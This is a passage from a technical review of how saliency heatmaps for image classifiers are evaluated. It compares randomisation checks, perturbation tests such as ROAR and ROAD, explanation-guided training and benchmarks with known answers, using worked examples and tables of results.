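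The argument also applies to SplitLRP, a recent LRP variant. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) split a trained network into two streams that have no negative weights and whose difference equals the original output, then run LRP on the split network. Because there are no negative weights to counteract the mixing in the table above, SplitLRP's maps may depend little on which class the relevance came from.

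Anyone choosing a method by how its maps look would have rated SplitLRP highly. Its brightest pixel fell on the object in 87% of photographs, compared with 46% for random maps and 68% for ordinary LRP computed down to the pixels. Its maps were also the most stable in the main comparison on VGG-16. However, it scored worse than a random map on both perturbation tests. Several other methods that produce coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM++ and occlusion, also scored below random on these tests, so the tests may favour scattered pixels. The low scores alone therefore don't show that SplitLRP's maps are unfaithful.

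### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld think guided backpropagation failed the tests partly because of the images used. In a picture of a single digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A random network may respond to the digit because it is there, and the correct map for the trained network highlights it too. If the two maps agree, the saliency method may not be at fault.

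They therefore built tasks where the correct map differs from what a random network would highlight:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy.
- They put two small photographs together, for example an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the photograph that belonged to a particular group of five classes. The network reached an accuracy of about 77%.

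In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, guided backpropagation passed all three tests. On the paired photographs, it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for the random one. On digits with an added shape, it highlighted whichever object the network had learned to name. The plain gradient behaved the same way, so they see no reason in these tests to prefer it over guided backpropagation.

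The evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, but it does refute the idea that guided backpropagation is just an edge detector, since an edge detector would highlight the baboon. It doesn't refute the image-recovery theory, because a network that never needs the baboon can learn to filter it out in its convolutional layers, and guided backpropagation would then recover what is left. For the same reason, the tasks don't test whether the method can distinguish between two classes the network knows, which it did badly on photographs with a cat and a dog. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the findings. It argues that such maps show the information from the input that the network used and don't score the inputs. If so, a person could use the map to see what got through the network, but not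 how much each part counted for a given class.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the weight test, in which researchers scramble the classifier's weights. They found that it disagreed with a perturbation test, in which they replaced the 30 hottest regions in each of 1,000 photographs, one after another, with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation does poorly on the weight test, but in the perturbation test it and several LRP variants clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

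One reason they give is that the weight test rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise images have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero, which the test counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the classifier and drew fresh noise each time would pass with top marks. The gradient of a deep network resembles noise, so part of its good score may come from that.

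They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, so a faithful map leaves the lake dark whether those upper layers are trained or random. Strongly active regions also tend to remain important. Suppose two equally large groups of units connect to a unit above with random weights, and one group is at least ten times as active as the other. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's matches or exceeds it no more than about 3% of the time. Finally, many networks have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer in such a network, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should also change little.

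These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a check of whether scrambling has any effect, and reject it only for comparing methods that pass. Their arguments also apply best while some trained layers remain. They don't explain why guided backpropagation gave the same X-ray map when every weight was random, whereas the image-recovery theory does. Guided backpropagation's good result with blurred regions isn't decisive, because Binder and colleagues' comparison doesn't include an edge detector, and one beat three real saliency methods in the earlier results on skin diseases.

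Passing the test proves little, as the noise example shows. Sarpong and Commey accordingly describe randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient.

Newer studies confirm that a verdict can depend on how many layers the researchers scramble and how they compare the maps. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad on a classifier of crop diseases, using 40 photographs of apple leaves. The values are rank correlations with the original map:

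| Layers scrambled | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classification layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| And the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| And four more blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad highlighted the diseased spots more often, so it would have scored higher on a localisation test. But its map barely depended on the top layers, which decide between the diseases. Leaf spots, like many scratches, are small, high-contrast marks that a method can find without any information about disease.

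In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), two measures of heatmap similarity disagree. After the researchers scrambled a vision transformer, its built-in heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original. Yet the overlap between the hottest tenth of patches in the two maps was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, $(1.2,1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,1,1.2)$ have a similarity of 0.99, although their brightest pixels are at opposite ends. The task also matters. Integrated Gradients did fairly well under randomisation in *GNN-VIEW* (2026), but that paper explains a weather model, not an image classifier.

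### Training a classifier to produce better-looking maps

Randomisation tests change the classifier and check whether the heatmap changes too. Explanation-guided training does the reverse, pushing the heatmap towards the object in the hope that the classifier will learn to use the object. If a heatmap that looks right reliably showed what the classifier used, making the heatmap look right should also make the classifier rely less on shortcuts.

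Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this by planting shortcuts in the training images. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the garment. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the background or an overall colour tint, depending on the version, and it matched the garment's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the images. The networks lost accuracy when tested on images with randomly assigned shortcuts, which confirms that they had learned to use the shortcuts.

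They compared four additions to the normal training objective:

| Addition | What it does |
|---|---|
| Invariance | Penalises heat outside the object |
| Alignment | Rewards heatmaps that match the object's outline |
| Sufficiency | Also trains on images that show only the object |
| Uncertainty | Teaches the network to be unsure when the object is hidden |

Invariance and alignment act on the heatmap, while sufficiency and uncertainty change the images. On average, the first two raised the share of heat inside the object by up to 14 percentage points, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on object-only images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but improved the look of the heatmaps less. The team chose the strength of each addition by its accuracy with random shortcuts, so the small gains, if anything, overstate the benefit.

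The method worked best where the shortcut was easy to cut away, as with the coloured square. Showing the network only the object removes the square completely but leaves any tint that also covers the object.

They also tested the networks on images that contained only the garment or only the shortcut, which directly checks what a classifier can use without needing a heatmap. Object-only training most reliably shifted the networks towards the garment. Invariance and alignment produced smaller, less consistent changes.

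The heatmap can shift onto the object while the network still relies on the square, possibly because the training used the plain gradient, which can be zero for an input that matters. If the classifier's score is flat for small changes in the square's colour, the gradient map will be dark there, even if removing the square would change the answer. Dembinsky and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits another of their results. The improvement in the heatmaps' appearance carried over to SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients much better than to occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide whole regions.

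The maps didn't become reliably more faithful either. Dembinsky and colleagues removed pixels starting with the hottest and, in a separate test, starting with the coldest, and measured how long the network kept its original answer. If a map is faithful, the answer should change early in the first test and late in the second. The faithfulness scores rose in some settings and fell in others. In one case with the coloured square, combining all four additions raised accuracy, reduced reliance on the square and moved the heat onto the garment, yet the faithfulness scores fell. Dembinsky and colleagues think the heat shifted away from the square more than the network's reliance on it did. The original maps had scored well because they correctly highlighted the square.

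The experiment used small artificial images, and natural shortcuts may behave differently. Still, it shows that a training procedure can make heatmaps look much better while barely improving the classifier. If a supplier has trained a classifier this way, a heatmap that falls neatly on the defect is weaker evidence than usual that the classifier used the defect, because the training selected for such heatmaps.

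### Sharper maps that scored worse

People tend to find a tight, sharp heatmap more convincing than a broad one. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, compared the two kinds on a small network that recognises the 38 hand signs of the Bangla alphabet with 96% accuracy. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little of the surroundings. Signs often differ only in the position of a finger, so the Grad-CAM++ maps look like the better explanation. They did worse on every measure over 200 test images:

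| Map | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | Average Drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% |
| Random order | 0.211 | 0.605 | Not reported |

Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the sharper maps are less faithful, because the network gathers evidence from the whole hand.

The Average Drop of 97.4% is the most dramatic figure and the least trustworthy. Average Drop multiplies the image by the heatmap, so a small map leaves nearly everything dark. Suppose a classifier draws equally on ten regions of an image, and its probability is the share of them left visible. A map that marks one region has a drop of 90%, and a map that marks all ten has a drop of 0. If revealing more of an image never lowers the probability, enlarging a map never worsens its score. Average Drop therefore penalises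 small maps, and part of the gap between 53.7% and 97.4% would exist even if both maps ranked the pixels equally well. The nearly black images are also unlike anything in the training data.

Deletion and insertion depend only on how the pixels are ranked, so the size of a map's bright area matters less. It still matters somewhat for insertion, because a compact map barely ranks the remaining pixels once its few bright ones are back. Grad-CAM++ achieved 78% of Grad-CAM's improvement over a random order on deletion and 60% on insertion. So the sharper maps are probably less faithful here, but by much less than their Average Drop scores suggest. To remove the effect of size, one could keep the same number of pixels from each map, say the top 10%, and compare the probabilities.

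Ahmed and Syfullah also scrambled the weights of the final stage and the classification layers, and the Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform. This rules out the possibility that Grad-CAM was only detecting edges, but the test was easy to pass. Grad-CAM builds its map from the final stage's feature maps, which scrambling that stage destroys.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Most of these studies test whether a heatmap depends on the classifier. An engineer looking at a convincing map needs to know, more specifically, how often the same method would produce an equally convincing map for a classifier that relied on something else. Researchers could measure this directly for a given kind of image.

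A team inspecting metal parts could train many classifiers on photographs of scratched and unscratched plates. For half of the classifiers, the team would add a small stamp to the scratched plates in the training data, well away from the scratch. To establish which cue each classifier used, they would test how its predictions change when they remove the stamp, cover the scratch, or add the stamp to unscratched plates. Inspectors would then judge heatmaps of scratched plates that carry the stamp, without knowing which classifier or method had produced them. For each method, the team would measure how often the heatmap looks right when the classifier uses the scratch and how often it looks right when the classifier uses the stamp.

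If those rates were 90% and 20%, a heatmap that looks right would be strong evidence of what the classifier used, and an engineer who started at 50% confidence could move to 82%. If guided backpropagation scored 90% on both, the look of its heatmaps would provide no such evidence, though the method might still have other uses. The experiment should include an edge detector and a network with random weights, since they take almost no effort to run and show how good a map can look without any learning.

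Dembinsky and colleagues' images already provide most of what the test needs, including shortcuts that the networks demonstrably use. The test would still need photographs from a real production line and judgements from people who don't know the answer. Its result would also apply only to shortcuts that are separate from the defect in the image. A classifier that wrongly relied on a scratch's colour would produce heat in the same place as one that correctly used its depth, so no inspector could tell the two apart by looking at the heatmaps.

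## Do faithfulness tests measure faithfulness?

A perturbation test relies on the assumption that pixels mattered if removing them lowers the classifier's output. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) checked this assumption in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million everyday photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the mean colour. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information. Missing information therefore accounts for only about 13 of the 76 percentage points that the original classifier lost. It lost the other 63 because it had not been trained on images like these.

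Scattered holes and one compact hole disturb an image in different ways, so a faithfulness test may favor some saliency methods over others. This effect would cancel out in a comparison if every method's alterations made the image equally unlike the classifier's training images.

### Retraining the classifier

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
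2. Replace the hottest 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the heatmaps.

They first tried this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the useless inputs as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

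On three photo collections, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal at every level and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad was no improvement. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients. If a pixel's gradient flips evenly between +5 and -5, SmoothGrad gives it 0 and both variants give it 25.

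The poor results may be partly due to how negative values were ranked. Pixels with strongly negative values rank last, even if the classifier responds to them strongly. When Hooker and colleagues squared the three basic maps before ranking the pixels, the maps did slightly better than random.

A more basic objection is that ROAR tests the wrong network. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that accuracy after retraining shows how well a method finds the dataset's key features, more than a particular model's. If every horse picture in the training data had the source tag, and the classifier used nothing else to recognise horses, a faithful heatmap would highlight the tag and ROAR would remove it. The new network would learn to recognise the horses themselves, accuracy would stay high, and ROAR would give the faithful heatmap a bad score.

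Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained network isn't the one being explained. They reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the image may contain the same information twice, in which case accuracy should drop sharply once both copies are gone. This reply works if the heatmap ranks both copies highly. But a faithful map of a classifier that ignores the horse need not rank the horse above the grass, so the drop may come no earlier than if pixels were removed at random.

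ROAR therefore helps find where the information about the labels is in a dataset. It is less suitable for finding what a particular inspection classifier used. It also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets.

### The shape of the holes

Retraining also creates a problem. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. If the heatmap is good, removing the pixels it ranks highest leaves a hole where the object was, and the new network can get the answer from the position of the hole.

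Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the pattern of missing pixels reveals about an image's class. They trained a network on the masks alone, which show only where pixels are missing. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

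They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For the class $C$, the mask $M$ and the altered image $x'$,

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right, which the test should measure, is what the remaining pixels reveal to someone who already knows the mask. The second is what the mask reveals by itself. The third is what the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. If the holes all have one conspicuous colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and nothing is subtracted from the leak in the second.

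This could be one reason real saliency methods did worse than random removal under ROAR. Unlike a random mask, which contains no information about the class, a mask that follows the object contains a lot, and this keeps accuracy high.

Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes missing pixels harder to see by replacing each one with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours are 100, 100, 100 and 160 and the diagonal ones are 100, 100, 160 and 160, the fill value is $460/6+520/12=120$ before the noise. Where neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

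They then ranked eight saliency methods with the old fill and the new one, and compared the rankings from different versions of the test. The values are rank correlations:

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Interpolated fill |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest pixels first and coldest first, with retraining | -0.01 | 0.61 |
| Hottest pixels first and coldest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, hottest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
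| With and without retraining, coldest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with the mean colour, one variant of SmoothGrad came last among four related methods if the hottest pixels were removed first, and first if the coldest were. With the interpolated fill, it came first in both cases, and retraining made so little difference that Rong and colleagues dropped it. ROAD takes 33 seconds to score a method that took ROAR 65 minutes. It also tests the original classifier, which answers the objection that retraining tests the wrong network.

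But consistent scores can share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heatmaps before running the tests. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the classifier. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78, although some of the differences were small.

This alone doesn't prove a fault, because a blurred map may really rank regions better than a speckled one, just as averaging noisy measurements can bring them closer to the truth without adding information. A comparison of two kinds of random removal gives stronger evidence. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs and retrained the classifier. Accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Neither kind of removal used the classifier to choose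 pixels, so ROAR clearly favours compact holes. This also casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

Song and colleagues also give a two-pixel example in which a map scores better after losing all its information about the model. Each pixel is black or white at random, and the label is the colour of pixel 1. The original heatmap ranks pixel 1 first for one model and pixel 2 first for another. For the second model, removing the top-ranked pixel leaves pixel 1 visible, so a retrained network classifies every image correctly. If a map always ranks pixel 1 first, the retrained network does no better than chance for either model. ROAR gives that map a better score, even though it is the same for every model.

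ROAD's interpolation probably also favours compact holes, because it can repair an isolated missing pixel almost perfectly but can't restore the middle of a large gap. One way to allow for this is to compare each heatmap with a control of the same texture, such as the same map shifted sideways or a map from another image, because random speckles are too easy to beat.

### What replaces a pixel

Removing a pixel always means giving it another value, and no value stands for "nothing here". In the three-pixel network, the image is $(2,1,1)$ and the score for class A is 4. Replacing one pixel at a time gives these scores:

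| Fill value | Pixel 1 replaced | Pixel 2 replaced | Pixel 3 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Removing pixel 1 with a fill of 2 leaves the score at 4, because the pixel's value was already 2. The order 1, 2, 3 had the best deletion AUC with a fill of 0, at 1/3 compared with a random average of 2. With a fill of 2, its AUC is 13/3, which is worse than the random average of 4.

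The best order is now 3, 1, 2, with an AUC of 10/3. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of $(2,2,2)$ produces this ranking, since its map is $(0,-1,1)$. So a deletion test can favour a method just because the method's baseline matches the test's fill value. For example, a test with black fill can favour Integrated Gradients with a black baseline over other methods.

Filling in part of an image can even make a real classifier more confident. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) put a black rectangle over part of the farmland in an aerial image, and the classifier's probability for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. They also note that black has no physical meaning in a thermal image, and that some other wavelength bands never record zero in practice.

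Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared four ways of removing patches from breast MRI scans. Their classifier, a vision transformer, sorted scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant" with an accuracy of 57%. Black and white fills lay far outside the range of real scans, and a third fill used each scan's own lowest value. The fourth approach, attention masking, needs no fill at all. It stops the transformer from attending to the removed patches. These are the deletion AUCs, averaged over the three classes, for a random map and three of the six methods:

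| Map | Black | Scan's lowest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout, which adds class gradients to attention rollout, came first with black fill. Grad-CAM came first with white fill and with the scan's lowest value, and the two tied under attention masking. The differences between them are well within the margin of error, so the changes in first place may be chance. The results with black fill are more worrying, because all the methods scored within about 0.01 of the random map. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse than random with black fill but beat the random map by almost 0.1 with attention masking. A team that had tested only with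 black fill might have concluded that none of the methods worked on this classifier.

Attention masking seems the best of the four for a transformer, though one trained only on whole images may also react oddly to missing patches. Convolutional networks can't use attention masking, so for them it makes sense to try several fills, including one that looks like the part without a defect, and to trust only the differences that appear with every fill.

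### High scores without an explanation

A heatmap can also get a high score by exploiting the test. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised the insertion score directly to see what kind of heatmap would score highest. Their method, EQO, uses gradient descent to find five nested masks, keeping between 10% and 90% of the image, that make the class score as high as possible. It then averages the masks to produce the heatmap.

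The insertion scores were far above those of any existing method, but the maps were fragmented and noisy. Zhang and McMillan suspected that the masked images reached the right answer by a different route inside the network. To check this, they took the original image and switched off the feature maps that the classifier needed most, one at a time, until the class probability had halved. Then they repeated the insertion test with those feature maps still off. If a heatmap restores the evidence that the classifier originally used, its score should drop considerably. The results for ResNet50 on ImageNet were:

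| Map | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Share of insertion AUC that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 43% |
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 82% |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 42% |

EQO kept most of its score when the feature maps that had mattered for the original image were switched off. Switching off the same number of random feature maps left nearly every method's score intact, so Grad-CAM's drop wasn't just the result of damaging the network. Even when the image was completely black, EQO could find masks that made ResNet50 predict the requested class 97% of the time, so the mask's pattern alone could produce the prediction.

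ClipGrad, the constraint in the last row, blocks any adjustment that would move the network's internal values further from those for the original image. Most of the gain in insertion then disappears, and so do the successes with black images.

Zhang and McMillan say their measure can rank methods but can't certify one, because any half-restored image changes the network's internal values to some extent. On a vision transformer, a similar check did not distinguish EQO from two established methods. Zhang and McMillan didn't try to exploit ROAD, whose fill might limit the effect.

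EQO shows the risk of optimising for the insertion test. Grad-CAM's formula doesn't use insertion, so there is no obvious way for it to inflate its score. The risk is greater for explainers trained on the tests, such as AHA, and for anyone who tries hundreds of settings and keeps the highest score. EQO also had the worst deletion AUC in the table, so running both tests would have raised suspicion here, but that wouldn't help against a method optimised for both.

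Some tests are so easy to satisfy that no optimisation is necessary. Just as a map of ones gets a perfect Average Drop, Domeniconi and colleagues point out that a map of zeros gets a perfect score for complexity, the part of ADCC that measures how much of the map is active. ADCC takes the harmonic mean of its three parts, but the map with 0.5 at nearly every pixel still gets through. Half of it is active, so it gets 0.5 for compactness. A method that always returns this map also passes the check for similar maps perfectly. If the darkened photograph lost 10% of its class probability, the combined score would be

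$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{1}+\frac{1}{0.5}+\frac{1}{0.9}}\approx0.73$$

Domeniconi and colleagues replaced Average Drop with ROAD and called the result ARCC. ROAD depends only on how a map ranks the pixels, not on its overall brightness, and here that ranking is almost arbitrary. With a ROAD score of 0.01, the same formula gives an ARCC score of 0.03. In their tests on 1,000 photographs and four networks, all three trivial maps they tried, including a random one, scored low on both ROAD and ARCC.

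ROAD depends only on how a map ranks pixels, so it can't detect changes in brightness that preserve the ranking, even when they make the map look very different. Raising every value to the power of 1/8 turns 0.1 into 0.75, so faint areas become bright. In one example, this left the ROAD score at 0.71 while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. However, ARCC fell partly because it gives smaller maps higher scores, which would unfairly penalize a faithful map of a classifier that uses the whole image.

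### Tests that disagree

Rong and colleagues report that Tomsett and colleagues (2020) found very little agreement between perturbation tests that don't retrain the classifier. In *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers*, Stassin, Corduant and colleagues (2023) grouped tests by what they are supposed to measure, such as faithfulness or robustness. Even within a group, the tests' rankings of saliency methods had little or no correlation. The faithfulness tests also barely distinguished between methods. Stassin and colleagues conclude that averaging several faithfulness tests into one score is unfounded.

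Klotz and colleagues found that the winner depended on both the test and the images. They compared five saliency methods on three collections of satellite and aerial images. One test was a version of faithfulness correlation and the other was IROF, which removes whole segments. The winners were:

| Images | Faithfulness correlation | IROF |
|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet | Grad-CAM (0.73) | DeepLIFT (0.59) |
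| DeepGlobe | Occlusion (0.75) | Occlusion (0.68) |
| Five Billion Pixels | Occlusion (0.81) | Grad-CAM (0.62) |

Occlusion had the highest average faithfulness correlation, but on BigEarthNet its IROF score of 0.48 was the lowest of the five methods and not far above the 0.44 of a random map.

As Shanklin and colleagues argued, the two tests check different interpretations of a map, so we should expect some disagreement. But that doesn't explain why the same test gives different results when only the fill value changes, or why changes that don't matter affect its results.

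Klotz and colleagues therefore evaluated the tests themselves. They added noise to the images or to the network's weights, sometimes too little to change the predicted class and sometimes enough to change it. A reliable test should give nearly the same scores and rankings after a minor change, and clearly different ones after a disruptive change. They rated each of ten tests from 0 to 1 on how well it met both requirements. The two stability tests scored 0.79 and 0.68, the two faithfulness tests 0.60 and 0.56, and the two localisation tests 0.52 and 0.51.

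Localisation tests did badly because one type of land often fills the whole image, in which case every heatmap falls inside the marked region and gets a perfect score. Faithfulness tests have trouble with such images too. After the team removed half of one farmland image, starting with the hottest pixels, the classifier still gave "agricultural land" a probability of 0.64, because the other half also showed farmland. Evenly textured products such as cloth could cause the same problem, because the evidence that a piece is free of defects is spread across all of it.

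The settings also affected reliability. IROF scored 0.58 with random fill values, 0.61 with black and 0.64 with the mean colour. Removing the coldest segments first, still with the mean colour, raised the score to 0.75.

A test can have a high reliability score without measuring faithfulness, or even anything useful. The stability test had a reliability of 0.68, but the random map scored better than every saliency method on two of the three collections. The random map produces similar-looking noise each time, so its maps change little on average.

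Poolpol and colleagues found another reason for changes in rank. Grad-CAM explains a chosen class, while attention rollout produces one map for all classes. In their main comparison, Grad-CAM had a deletion AUC of 0.336 and rollout 0.413. When they averaged the size of Grad-CAM's evidence over the three classes, so that the map no longer depended on the chosen class, its AUC rose to 0.475, close to the random map's 0.512. Some of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from explaining a chosen class. That helps an engineer who wants to know why the classifier labelled an image "scratch", but it doesn't show that gradients locate evidence better than attention does.

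### Tests with known answers

If researchers know which parts of an image a classifier used, they can check both saliency methods and the tests that rank them. One approach, used in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024), is to arrange four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two of the target class and two of other classes. If the classifier can tell the classes apart, the evidence for "tabby cat" should lie in the cat pictures, not the sports car pictures.

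A mosaic of pictures from different classes makes it possible to score a heatmap like a classifier. Suppose a heatmap for the class "cat" puts 60 units of positive heat and 10 of negative on the cat pictures, and 20 of positive and 30 of negative on the car pictures. Precision is the share of positive heat that falls in the right pictures, $60/80=0.75$. Specificity is the share of heat in the wrong pictures that is negative, $30/50=0.6$. Methods that produce only positive heat have no meaningful specificity. On mosaics from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, no method did well on every measure. The best average specificity with ResNet50 was below 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

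Fresz and colleagues also checked whether their measures give repeatable results, using an approach that Tomsett and colleagues had borrowed from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing. Psychologists can't look up a person's true level of anxiety, but they can check whether different raters agree. Here, each mosaic acts as a rater and ranks the saliency methods. Krippendorff's alpha measures the agreement:

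$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement between the raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. With ResNet50, precision had an alpha of 0.88 on cats and cars, so the disagreement between mosaics was 12% of what chance would predict. On all of ImageNet alpha was 0.71, and with VGG11, a smaller network, it stayed below 0.6. When alpha is that low, the method with the best average may well not be the best for a given image.

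They then checked whether different saliency methods scored low on the same mosaics. Most correlations were below 0.8. The exceptions were classes the network itself confused, such as two similar breeds of mountain dog, where several methods failed on the same mosaics. A low score can therefore come from the network, the method or the picture, so it helps to check the network's accuracy first.

A good test needs this kind of agreement, but agreement isn't enough. A test that always scored the blurrier map higher would have an alpha of 1. Fresz and colleagues admit that a method that highlighted a single pixel in the right picture would get perfect scores on their measures. The mosaics also don't control for which part of a picture the network uses. If all the cats sat on the same sofa, heat on the sofa would count as correct. Even the location of the evidence in the cat pictures is an assumption,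 since the network processes the whole grid at once. Fresz and colleagues describe a variant by Rao and colleagues that removes this doubt by giving each picture its own classifying layers, so the other pictures can't affect the answer.

Artificial images allow closer control. In Tjoa and Guan's pictures of cells, the answer is known down to the part of the cell. Domeniconi and colleagues placed filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, and the networks were about 99% accurate on new images, so the networks must have used the shapes. The team computed heatmaps with ten methods on four networks and measured each heatmap's similarity to the shape's outline. Of the tests they compared with this similarity, ARCC agreed best and Average Drop worst.

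This is good evidence against Average Drop, but weaker evidence for ARCC. A network can recognise a triangle from one corner, and a faithful heatmap would then mark only that corner. The team's cosine similarity would penalise such a map. A map that evenly marks a quarter of the shape's pixels and nothing else scores only 0.5. So the images show that heat on the background is unfaithful, but not how a faithful map should spread heat over the shape.

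FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds from 2023, lets researchers measure the importance of each part by removing it, such as the beak or the wings, and recording how much the network's output changes. They don't have to choose a fill value, because removing the beak leaves a bird without a beak rather than a bird with a black square on its face. According to Domeniconi and colleagues, the score combines three tests of the heatmap: whether it includes the parts the network needs, whether its values match the measured effects, and whether it changes correctly with the class. On these birds, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well, and Average Drop again came last. Although ROAD is probably biased towards compact holes, its good results on two quite different sets of images are the best evidence in its favour.

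### From planted evidence to a real classifier

An engineer can use planted evidence to reject a method or a test. If a method misses a stamp that the classifier has been shown to rely on, or a test gives a better score to a map that leaves the stamp out, there is little reason to trust that method or test when the evidence is a hairline crack. Success is less informative because planted cues are usually compact, easy to see and sufficient for the answer. A method that finds them may still fail when a classifier combines faint evidence from all over the image. Training on planted cues also produces a different classifier, an objection that also applies to ROAR.

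The experiment is more helpful the closer it is to the real task, with the same kind of network, the same camera and a cue about as large and faint as the defects. It would then cover most of what matters, but nobody would yet know what the real classifier uses.

A factory can avoid this problem by changing the part itself, which isn't possible for the subjects of most photographs. A team could photograph a set of metal plates, scratch them and photograph them again in the same position. The difference in class score between the two photographs of a plate is the effect of the scratch on the real classifier. Both are ordinary photographs, with no fill value and no unfamiliar holes. The team could also vary the lighting, the background and any other cue the classifier might have picked up.

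These measurements would show which heatmaps give the most heat to the changes that affect the classifier most. The team could then run deletion, insertion, IROF and ROAD on the same heatmaps to see which test ranks the methods in the same order as the measurements do. The comparison should include blurred and shifted maps to reveal any bias toward compact holes. It should also cover several classifiers that rely on different cues, because a test might agree with the measurements by chance on a single classifier.

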